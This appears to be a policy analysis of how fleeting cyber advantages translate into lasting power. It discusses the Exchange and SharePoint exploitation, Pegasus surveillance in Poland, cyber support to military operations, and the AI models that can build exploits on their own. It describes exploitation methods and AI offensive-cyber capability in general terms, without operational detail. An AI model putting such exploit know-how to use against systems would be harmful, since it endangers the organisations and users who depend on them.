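Attacks on Exchange, Microsoft's email server, show how quickly one exploit can spread among Chinese groups. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft disclosed four flaws in Exchange that a group it called Hafnium had used in limited and targeted attacks. The security company ESET had seen other groups using the same flaws since 28 February. WeLiveSecurity's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* points out that these groups must have got the details without reverse-engineering the patch, which had not yet been released. The day after the patch came out, many more groups began breaking into servers in large numbers. In some cases several groups were inside the same organisation, according to ESET's *Number of APT groups exploiting the latest Exchange vulnerabilities grows*.

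Attackers were targeting SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, by 7 July 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) names two Chinese state groups and a third, probably also based in China, which started deploying ransomware on 18 July. Attackers found ways around Microsoft's first patch, and the company released a second on 21 July (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The attackers breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

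| | Exchange, 2021 | SharePoint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited the flaws as zero-days | Hafnium, then Tick, LuckyMouse, Calypso and the Winnti Group | At least two groups |
| Joined after the patch | Many more, including Tonto Team and Mikroceen | At least three more groups |
| What the patch did not remove | Web shells | Web shells, scheduled tasks and stolen keys |

A web shell is a small program on a server that carries out an intruder's commands. Hundreds were still on American Exchange servers at the end of March 2021, four weeks after the patch, according to HSToday's *Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited to U.S. Over COVID-19 Research Cyberattacks*. In the SharePoint attacks, intruders also copied the cryptographic keys that a server uses to recognise its own data. They could still get in after a customer installed the patch, unless the customer also replaced the keys.

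The rush just before the Exchange patch fits the timing model's prediction for holders who learn that a patch is days away. Nobody has shown publicly that these groups knew the date, but Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese companies of leaking details. Both belonged to a programme that gave security firms early notice of flaws so they could protect their customers. After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries with reporting laws like China's. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) adds that Microsoft would not say whether it had found a leak in the SharePoint case.

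The 48-hour rule can't explain the Exchange campaign, which came six months before the rule took effect. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, thinks Chinese groups probably share exploits partly because the same developers supply several groups. American prosecutors describe a similar division of labour. They allege that MSS officers in Shanghai directed a contract hacker, Xu Zewei, and that he carried out part of the Hafnium campaign. Xu appeared in an American court in April 2026 after being extradited, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited*.

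### Whether small gains add up

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states can shift the balance of power through campaigns of small gains, each too minor to provoke a war. On this view, the life of a single exploit hardly matters, because the campaign continues with the next one. Harknett and Smeets had already argued that stolen weapons designs could add up to such a shift.

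The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly warns that the United States could lose its remaining advantage in cyberspace unless it secures a steady supply of exploits. According to *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025), the warning is based on interviews with officials, security researchers and leaders in the exploit business. These people know the trade well, but some of them would benefit if the government bought more exploits.

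Gains could accumulate in exploit development itself, with one exploit helping to produce the next. In 2025, hackers using BRICKSTORM went after technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. If they obtained a product's source code, they could look for new flaws in it and then attack the product's customers. Google's researchers describe this as a possibility and have not traced a particular zero-day to stolen code.

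Hackers can turn source code into power unusually easily because they already have the skills to use it. A jet engine design is of little use without skilled workers, suppliers and years of testing. Diplomatic emails help only if someone reads the right ones, understands them and persuades a minister to act before circumstances change. Suppose, for illustration, that one theft in five contains something valuable, one in five of those reaches someone who understands it, and that person acts on one in five. Then only one theft in 125 changes anything, and a campaign with 400 victims produces about three useful results. Those may still be worth having, especially if another campaign follows next year, but counting victims greatly overstates the gain.

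Rivals also spy on each other, so some of the gains cancel out. China's power has grown for many other reasons, which makes it hard to tell how much espionage contributed. The theory would have much better support if its proponents could trace a particular weapon, or a better deal in a negotiation, to a series of thefts and show that it made a difference.

Continuous supply also makes it harder to test for a lasting strategic gain, meaning one that remains after an advantage has ended. If China replaces every exploit it loses, its general advantage hasn't ended, and maintaining it does not yet count as a lasting gain. The test can still be applied to what remains after a target removes the intruders. The public record of the Exchange and SharePoint campaigns shows extensive access but does not connect it to any later change in power.

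### Spyware companies as suppliers

Governments that can't find enough exploits themselves can pay a company for access to phones. The Israeli firm NSO Group sells Pegasus, and a group of companies called Intellexa sells Predator. Both programs copy a phone's messages and files and can turn on its microphone and camera. The vendor has to replace an exploit when Apple or Google patches the flaw it uses, so the customer pays for continued access more than for any particular exploit.

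Apple patched flaws used by NSO's Pegasus spyware in 2016, 2021 and 2023, and WhatsApp patched another in May 2019, yet NSO stayed in business. In late 2025, Google's researchers attributed 15 zero-days since 2021 to Intellexa, or roughly three a year. Charrier and colleagues call the company a "prolific procurer" as well as a user of zero-days, which suggests that it buys some exploits from others.

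Phones have become harder to break into, and an attack may now need a chain of three or more flaws. If each flaw independently has an 87% chance of surviving the year, a chain of three has only a 66% chance of surviving intact. But the vendor may need to replace only the flaw that stopped working. This favours a company with a large stock of partial exploits and many customers to share the cost.

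For the first time, in 2025, Google's researchers attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

| Who used the zero-days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors and their customers | No more than state espionage groups | No more than state espionage groups | More than state espionage groups |
| Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
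| Criminal groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total, including unattributed cases | 100 | 78 | 90 |

Since Chinese groups alone used at least ten, the vendors and their customers must have used at least 11. The comparison somewhat overstates the vendors' activity, because a chain of three flaws in a phone counts as three zero-days, while a spy who enters a router through a single flaw adds only one. The count also covers only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. Many of the vendors' customers are governments, so the count is better evidence of who supplies the exploits than of who does the spying.

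Vendors weaken Smeets's argument that short-lived cyberweapons favour great powers, because a medium-sized country can afford to buy spyware without employing any exploit developers. Poland paid at least 33.4 million złoty (roughly €8 million) for Pegasus, plus running costs. Siedlecka (2026), in *Raport ws. Pegasusa. Tusk*, gives this figure and 578 recorded uses, which works out at about 58,000 złoty per use.

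The customer also becomes dependent on the vendor. Poland's contract barred it from using Pegasus on Russian or Belarusian numbers. A forensic report by Poland's domestic intelligence agency found that NSO controlled the server that infected the phones and had the technical means to read what Poland collected. According to *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026), there is no public proof that NSO did so.

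### Pegasus in Poland

Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau acquired Pegasus in 2017, under the national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS). Confirmed cases range from March 2018 to August 2021, according to a report by a European Parliament delegation. One victim, the head of a public relations agency, was put under surveillance 61 times by November 2019, or about three times a month. Polish use of Pegasus continued for at least two years after WhatsApp's patch of May 2019.

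The best-known target was Krzysztof Brejza, who managed the opposition's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. The bureau's operators hacked his phone several times during the campaign, and state media broadcast altered material from it. The operators also reportedly hacked Jacek Karnowski while he was working on the opposition's Senate campaign (Charlish, *Poland may form commission to probe spyware use at turn of year*).

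In 2019 PiS kept its majority in the lower house, but the opposition won control of the Senate (International IDEA, 2023). The Senate then investigated Pegasus for 18 months. In September 2023 its commission concluded that the use of Pegasus had been illegal and had compromised the fairness of the 2019 election. A European Parliament inquiry had reached a similar view a few months earlier. Notes From Poland's *Senate commission finds Polish government's use of Pegasus spyware to be illegal* (2023) quotes the inquiry's description of a surveillance system "designed to keep the ruling majority and the government in power".

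PiS lost that power in the October 2023 election, and a coalition led by Donald Tusk took office in December. The lower house then held its own inquiry, which adopted its final report in October 2026. The inquiry also judged the purchase and use of Pegasus illegal, and sent prosecutors 11 notifications of suspected crimes.

PiS says the government used Pegasus only with court approval, against people it had legitimate reasons to suspect. Its politicians call the latest inquiry political revenge, according to naTemat's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?*. They have some reason to question its motives, since Tusk says the previous government monitored him and his family, and his coalition controlled the inquiry. However, the inquiry found that the applications to the courts did not mention Pegasus. Judges may therefore have thought they were approving ordinary wiretaps, without realising that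 the software could also copy messages from before their orders.

An election can be unfair even if the same side would have won anyway. PiS finished about 16 percentage points ahead of Brejza's alliance in 2019, so the hacked messages probably did not decide who came first. But PiS won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, only four more than it needed for a majority. A small effect in a few districts could have been enough to let it govern alone for another four years. Nobody has shown that Pegasus had such an effect, and it would be very hard to measure now.

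### What expiring tools can do for a government at home

NSO kept Pegasus working through at least one public patch, and the bureau used it for more than three years. Its value to PiS was limited by the difficulty of turning private messages into votes, rather than by expiring exploits. Even if the spying helped in 2019, it did not keep PiS in government after the next election. That result is only weak evidence that spyware doesn't help a government that is still using it, because the last confirmed case of spying came two years before the election.

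Pegasus also belonged to the state rather than the party. A government that expands its surveillance powers passes them to its opponents when it loses an election. Siedlecka thinks the Polish services probably still use similar systems, and she criticises the new government for not even trying to regulate them.

The lasting result for the former government has mostly been legal trouble. By December 2026 prosecutors had granted 44 people victim status and had nine suspects. Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister at the time, went to Hungary in December 2025 and later to the United States, and Poland has asked for his extradition. Prosecutors have also charged former intelligence chiefs, two of whom deny wrongdoing, according to Polskie Radio.

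PiS has kept more influence through elections and appointments. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Poland* (2026) describes how the party's candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency in 2025. He later refused to swear in five of the eight judges parliament had elected to the Constitutional Tribunal. The tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, kept the new judges out of the building until his recent suspension. As a prosecutor in 2017, Święczkowski had written a legal opinion that helped clear the way for Pegasus. His later post let the party's allies obstruct the new government long after the last known Pegasus infection.

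Poland is an unrepresentative case because so much about it is public. Its parliament could investigate because the government had lost control of one house and then the other. In Hungary, where there is also evidence of spyware use against the opposition, Viktor Orbán lost power in 2026. A government that stayed in power with the help of spyware would probably not publish an inquiry into that help.

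The Polish result also depends on elections that the opposition could still win. Where the police can jail an organiser for what they find on his phone, spying can weaken the opposition without changing any votes. A single infection could remove an opponent for years, even if the exploit is later patched.

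## Cyber attacks timed to the start of a military operation

Switching off an enemy's communications for a few hours can greatly help an attacker whose troops or aircraft move during those hours. Gartzke, who is sceptical about cyberwar, accepts this, provided the attacker uses the time to do something that repairs cannot undo, such as destroying an army or occupying a city. States with forces ready to do so are usually powerful already, so he expects cyberattacks mostly to reinforce existing differences in strength. He argues from how states win wars and concessions, not from data, but several operations since 2022 have met his condition.

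### The attack on Viasat

Early on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to KA-SAT, a broadband satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

The intrusion took about 12 hours. Around 6 p.m. Kyiv time on 23 February, the attackers began trying to log in to the virtual private network (VPN) that gave administrators access to a management centre in Turin, and they got in after several failed attempts, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. They then found servers that showed how many modems were online, and another that could send the modems software. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that just after 5 a.m. the next morning, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with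 traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. From about 6:15 a.m., large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes, because the attackers had sent them commands that overwrote key data in their memory.

Accounts differ on whether the cyberattack or the missile strikes came first. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) puts the attack before the invasion. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023), who studied the incident for a European database of cyberattacks, put the first missiles an hour before the malicious traffic. Either way, the modems failed when Ukraine's commanders most needed communications.

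The attackers did not use a zero-day. Viasat at first blamed a misconfigured VPN. In 2023 its security chief said the company still did not know how the hackers had first got in, and that it had considered whether an insider was involved. Just Security's *AcidRain Malware and Viasat Network Downtime in Ukraine* raises the possibility that Russia was saving its zero-days for a stronger opponent, though it may not have needed one. CyberScoop reported at the time that Thomas Rid thought the attack had taken less preparation than people assumed. Even so, the attackers knew the network well and had presumably written the modem-wiping program before that evening.

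They disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems, or more than a third. These included most of the active modems in Ukraine, but only several thousand victims were there, while tens of thousands were elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept turning.

A second attack hindered the recovery. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* describes how the hackers sent Viasat's servers more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so that disconnected modems could not reconnect. They also targeted particular terminals, but Viasat has not been able to determine exactly which ones.

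### How much Ukraine lost

On 15 March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that the Viasat hack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". He would not elaborate, and many people took him to mean military communications. In September he gave Zero Day a very different account, reported in *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. He said the armed forces mainly used land lines, with satellite links as a backup, so commanders could still coordinate their forces.

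The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Zhora had not mentioned the army in March. But he may have had reasons to stress the damage while Ukraine was appealing for help and to play it down six months later.

Critics of the second account pointed out that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed the satellite backup if Russia jammed their radios. Government contracts show that military and police units used KA-SAT, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to have a huge effect, and mobile networks never went down. A tank brigade commander described military communications as completely paralysed, but the cause in that report was jamming.

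Kerttunen and colleagues also conclude that the military effect was limited, but their conclusion is weaker support than it seems because their claim about land lines relies on the same interview. Zhora's later account is still more credible because it explains how the army kept communicating. Nobody has published figures on which units lost contact or for how long, so a serious local effect remains possible.

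### What Russia still had a month later

By late March 2022 Russia had little advantage left from the attack. Viasat had stabilised the network within days, and Kerttunen and colleagues report that Ukraine restored its satellite and internet connections within two days. The flood of requests lasted several weeks, and many customers were still waiting for working modems. But by 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, enough for at least two-thirds of the disabled modems. By then the Russian army had failed to take Kyiv and was about to withdraw from the area around it.

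Ukraine also got a better satellite service after the attack. Its digital minister asked Elon Musk for access to Starlink, which Musk's company SpaceX runs, and Musk agreed. Kerttunen and colleagues credit Starlink with making later precision drone strikes possible. The minister might have asked for it anyway, since the invasion threatened every other network too. Ukraine also became dependent on a supplier who later restricted military use. Still, if the aim was to deprive Ukraine of satellite communications, the attack failed within weeks.

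Russia's access also became less useful after the attack. The Record reports that Viasat moved the service to new infrastructure and that hackers who kept attacking the company had to change their methods far more often.

Russia had an army ready to use the interval the cyber attack created, as Gartzke's argument requires, but it still gained nothing lasting. The invasion failed to take Kyiv for reasons that had little to do with the disabled modems. If the city had fallen in three days, many analysts would probably have called the same attack a decisive contribution.

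### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

American forces entered Caracas on 3 January 2026, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to the United States. The operation used 150 aircraft and followed long planning by the military and intelligence agencies, according to Breaking Defense's *150 aircraft, cyber effects and ‘overwhelming force’* (2026). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had combined different effects to open a path for the helicopters. Defense One (2026) reports that air strikes disabled air defences along the route. President Trump said the lights of Caracas were turned off because of "a certain expertise".

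| Part of the operation | Evidence of a cyber contribution | What force or jamming did |
|---|---|---|
| Locating Maduro | The CIA's deputy director credits cyber operations | Not applicable |
| Cutting the power | Unnamed officials, and a hint from Trump | Gunfire and explosives damaged at least three substations |
| Disabling air defences | Unnamed officials say hackers disrupted radar | Air strikes and electronic warfare |
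| Seizing Maduro | None | Special forces landed by helicopter |

The power cut is the best-known effect attributed to cyber attack, but also one of the least certain. Photographs and videos show bullet holes, destroyed equipment and oil leaks at the substations. In CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, power-grid and military experts say this damage alone could explain the outages. Power would be expected to return within minutes after a purely digital attack, but a Venezuelan engineer in contact with a team there said that very few areas recovered that quickly. Most affected areas were without power for a couple of hours, which fits physical damage better. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, located the damaged substations, and the state utility listed the lines that were out of service.

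Hackers may still have caused some of the outages, or cut the power briefly before the shooting started. General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, confirmed in April that his staff had contributed "cyber effects and intelligence", but *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026) does not specify which effects.

It is equally hard to tell how much hacking helped disable the air defences. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that jamming or bombs could have disabled them without hacking, and that some may already have been in poor condition. According to Radio Santa Fe's *Fuerza Espacial de EE.UU revela las armas utilizadas en Venezuela* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in October on the Space Force's electromagnetic warfare systems, which had created a protective "bubble" for the operation.

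Using several methods against one target makes sense for the attacker, although it makes it harder for analysts to tell afterwards which one worked. Suppose a cyberattack and jamming each have an independent 80% chance of blinding a radar station. The chance that both fail is only 4%, compared with 20% for either alone, which is a large benefit to helicopter crews.

Spying was probably the most important cyber contribution. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that cyber operations had provided the intelligence that let special forces find Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing. *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) calls his statement the most public acknowledgement so far of the role of digital resources in one of the Trump administration's major operations. Ellis was praising his own agency,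 so it is reasonable to discount his claim somewhat. But US forces could have bombed a radar station if a cyberattack on it had failed, and they had no comparable substitute for knowing where Maduro was.

Maduro remained in American custody long after power returned to Caracas, which makes this a much better example than Viasat of a brief advantage with lasting results. His removal did not immediately bring down his government, and in January Trump accepted his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as the person to deal with. Trump also announced that Venezuela would hand over up to 50 million barrels of oil, while the state oil company said talks were continuing. If the United States keeps its increased influence over Venezuela, the operation will meet the test for a lasting strategic gain, though most of the credit would belong to the force that carried it out and the intelligence behind it.

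### Air strikes on Iran

The American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 relied on a cyber attack for an even shorter time. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* cites unnamed officials, who said that hackers had attacked one device on a military network connected to the sites. The device, which could have been a router or a server, was easier to reach than the defended systems inside. The disruption helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at the American aircraft, which hit all three sites in under half an hour. Cyber Command confirmed supporting the operation but gave no details. By then Israel had been bombing Iran, including its air defences, for more than a week, so the aircraft might have got through anyway.

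Half an hour was long enough to drop the bombs, and restoring the network afterwards did not repair the enrichment plants. The strategic result was less complete than the physical damage because Iran kept its enriched uranium.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, Caine described cyber and space forces as among the "first movers". He said they had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors, according to Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, the CIA had passed on his location from a human source, and Israel already had access to Iranian traffic cameras. The attackers also disrupted mobile phone towers near him so that nobody could warn his guards, and the disruption had to last only until the missiles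 arrived.

In these operations, the attackers chose when to strike, and their cyber tools had to work only once. Those conditions favour an exploit that might stop working within the first day. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy specialist, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were ideal cases for this kind of cyber support and warned against drawing conclusions from them about a war with China.

### What studies of many operations found

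In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied cyber operations as a means of coercion. They compiled 192 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that the target made a concession in about one in twenty. This result is consistent with the cases of Venezuela and Iran, where the attackers were not waiting for a concession and a database of concessions would miss most of what the cyberattack contributed to the raid.

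*Invisible Digital Front* (2019), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, addresses the question more directly. They compared 1,841 cyberattacks with more than 26,000 acts of violence in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, day by day, to see whether either predicted the other. The cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. Data on the war in Syria gave a similar result. But most of these attacks were fairly crude, such as flooding websites with traffic, so their average effect over two years is weak evidence about what one carefully prepared attack could do on the first night of a war.

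*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by Lennart Maschmeyer, offers an explanation for the weak results. Hackers want speed, intensity and control, but improving one tends to worsen the other two. An attacker in a hurry has less time to learn how a system works, so the effect is likely to be weaker or less predictable. A more destructive attack is more likely to spread beyond its target or expose the attacker too early. Maschmeyer used interviews, leaked documents and forensic evidence to examine five major disruptive operations against Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, and found that this trade-off had limited the strategic value of all five.

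The Viasat attack fits the pattern fairly well. The attackers disabled the modems in under an hour, but most of their victims were outside Ukraine and the damage was repairable. The American operations appear to have been better controlled, but they required long preparation. One retired admiral told CyberScoop that finding the cyber targets for the Caracas operation had probably taken months, compared with days for the physical targets.

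Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) find in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that cyber operations have affected the battlefield only when the attacker was far stronger than its opponent. Their examples are Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, the American campaign against the Islamic State's online networks in 2016, and Venezuela. This agrees with Gartzke, but it also means that cyber operations have worked only where the attacker would probably have won without them.

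One objection to all these studies is that they omit successful secret operations. Outsiders know about very few of the missions counted in Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Many of those missions were defensive or routine, so the figure isn't comparable with the 192 operations. A government that gives way under secret pressure also has good reason not to admit it.

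Missing cases would reverse the finding on concessions only if they were numerous and mostly successes. Raising the success rate from one in twenty to one in four would take about 50 hidden successes and no hidden failures. But failures are also easy to hide, because an operation that achieves nothing may go unnoticed. Missing cases are a bigger problem for claims about military support. Details of Cyber Command's part in the June 2025 strikes became public only months later, and only because officials chose to discuss it.

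Bahrami and colleagues think AI could make the temporary effects of cyber attacks matter without an invasion or a raid, by letting attackers strike again before the target recovers. If recovery takes two days and an attacker can strike once a month, the target is offline about 7% of the time. If the attacker can strike every two days, the target stays offline. The effects of each attack would still be reversible, but the disruption would last as long as the attacker could keep up the pace. Defenders can also use AI to speed up repairs, so the result depends on which side speeds up more.

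## Claude Mythos Preview and the months before others caught up

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The model could find flaws and build working exploits with hardly any human help, so Anthropic kept it from the public while its partners repaired their software. This short-lived lead is unusually easy to study because Anthropic said publicly that it would soon end, and independent testers measured how fast others caught up.

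### How far behind OpenAI was

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so the lead began before the announcement on 7 April, but outsiders can only count from that date.

An April report put OpenAI about six months behind Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, and some people thought it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked this by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and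 GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The difference is four or five months of normal progress, close to the six months in the April report. This estimate is rough because the 90% confidence interval for Mythos Preview alone runs from 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI also explains why the two models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that partners received in April. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the first benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

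OpenAI closed the gap in less than four months. On 23 June, 77 days after the announcement, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI had probably started much of this work before April. Released models show what a company could do some time ago, so outsiders can misjudge a lead by months even if they read the test scores correctly.

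### How far behind open-weight models were

OpenAI can watch how people use its models and cut off customers who misuse them, but nobody can do this once a developer has published a model's weights. How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier is therefore especially important to defenders. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured this lag.

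AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, some of which a data analyst might manage while others usually require deep expertise. It also tested them on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to break into. On a range called The Last Ones, the model has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with a similar score and counted the months between their release dates. In Gan's terms, this gap is a calendar lag.

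GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the lag was four months. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI's overall result of 4 to 7 months therefore combines results for two kinds of work and is not a margin of error around one number. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or is bad at carrying out long plans.

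In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models were catching up. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. The short lag does not seem to be limited to hacking. Epoch AI found an average open-weight lag of four months across AI abilities in general since January 2026.

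None of this shows how long the lead that began in April would last. *How far behind are open models?* notes that a measured gap can apply either to the date when the leader reached a level or to the date when the follower did. AISI's figure applies to June, when an open model had reached the level of February's best closed models. Mythos Preview came after February and was an unusually large jump, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat it.

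### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and held back the weights for two weeks to test the model's safety. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, selected security partners helped with the testing, and Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. Anyone could then download the model, less than five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

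In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) says he thinks GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous. Anthropic researchers come close to agreeing. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits on its own. Writing in the trade press, Abdullahi (2026) was slightly more cautious in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describing the Chinese model as near Mythos Preview rather than equal to it.

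Rankings put GLM-5.3 further back. In August, the consulting firm Booz Allen still ranked Mythos well ahead. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index. Six to seven months before August was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model but behind the leading closed ones.

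The two sides are answering different questions. Lambert, like Fasano and colleagues, asks whether a model can build a complete exploit on its own at all, and GLM-5.3 can. The rankings measure how often a model succeeds and on how difficult a target. Z.ai's best-known result is GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym, which is higher than the score of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newer models. That result doesn't settle how often GLM-5.3 succeeds on difficult targets, because in CyberGym the model gets a description of a known flaw and only has to crash the program, which is much easier than taking control of it. Epoch AI already considered the benchmark essentially saturated in June. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) also reports that the model did worse than Western ones on other security tests.

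Epoch AI's figures also give a rough idea of when an open model might match Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, the trend reaches its level in November 2026. An open model six or seven months behind the trend would reach that level in May or June 2027. If Mythos Preview was only three months ahead, the low end of the confidence interval, an open model could match it as early as January 2027.

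| What counts as catching up | First model to do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company beats Anthropic on some key benchmarks | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Within 77 days |
| Anyone can download a model that builds complete exploits on its own | GLM-5.3 | After about 143 days |
| An open model equals Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index | Not GLM-5.3 | Probably in 2027 |

The second row matters most to a criminal who wants to break into one popular program. A developer that wants to stay ahead in research should care more about the third.

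### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to the project. Some of the flaws the model found were very old, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. That flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

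By 22 May, 45 days after the launch, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, where far more serious flaws had been found than fixed.

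| Serious flaws in open-source code, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Flaws they confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Flaws maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that maintainers had agreed to receive unchecked. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them.

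Repair became the bottleneck because it still needed people at almost every step. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it was, check that nobody had already fixed it and write a report. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, then had to write a patch that did not break anything else. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that scanned their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they didn't have to persuade anyone else to do the work.

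The 14% patch rate probably looks worse than it was. Most reports were still within the 90 days maintainers usually get before the finder publishes a flaw, and Anthropic may have missed some patches released without a public notice. Even so, the project could find flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them.

It is also unclear how much of this depended on Anthropic's lead. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but some of that increase may have come from the money spent on searching. The security company AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented. In curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's clearest advantage was in building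 exploits. That still helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so they waste less time on false alarms.

### Exploits built from patches

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch, work out what flaw the patch fixed, and attack users who have not installed it. This used to take weeks, and few people had the skill to do it. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do it.

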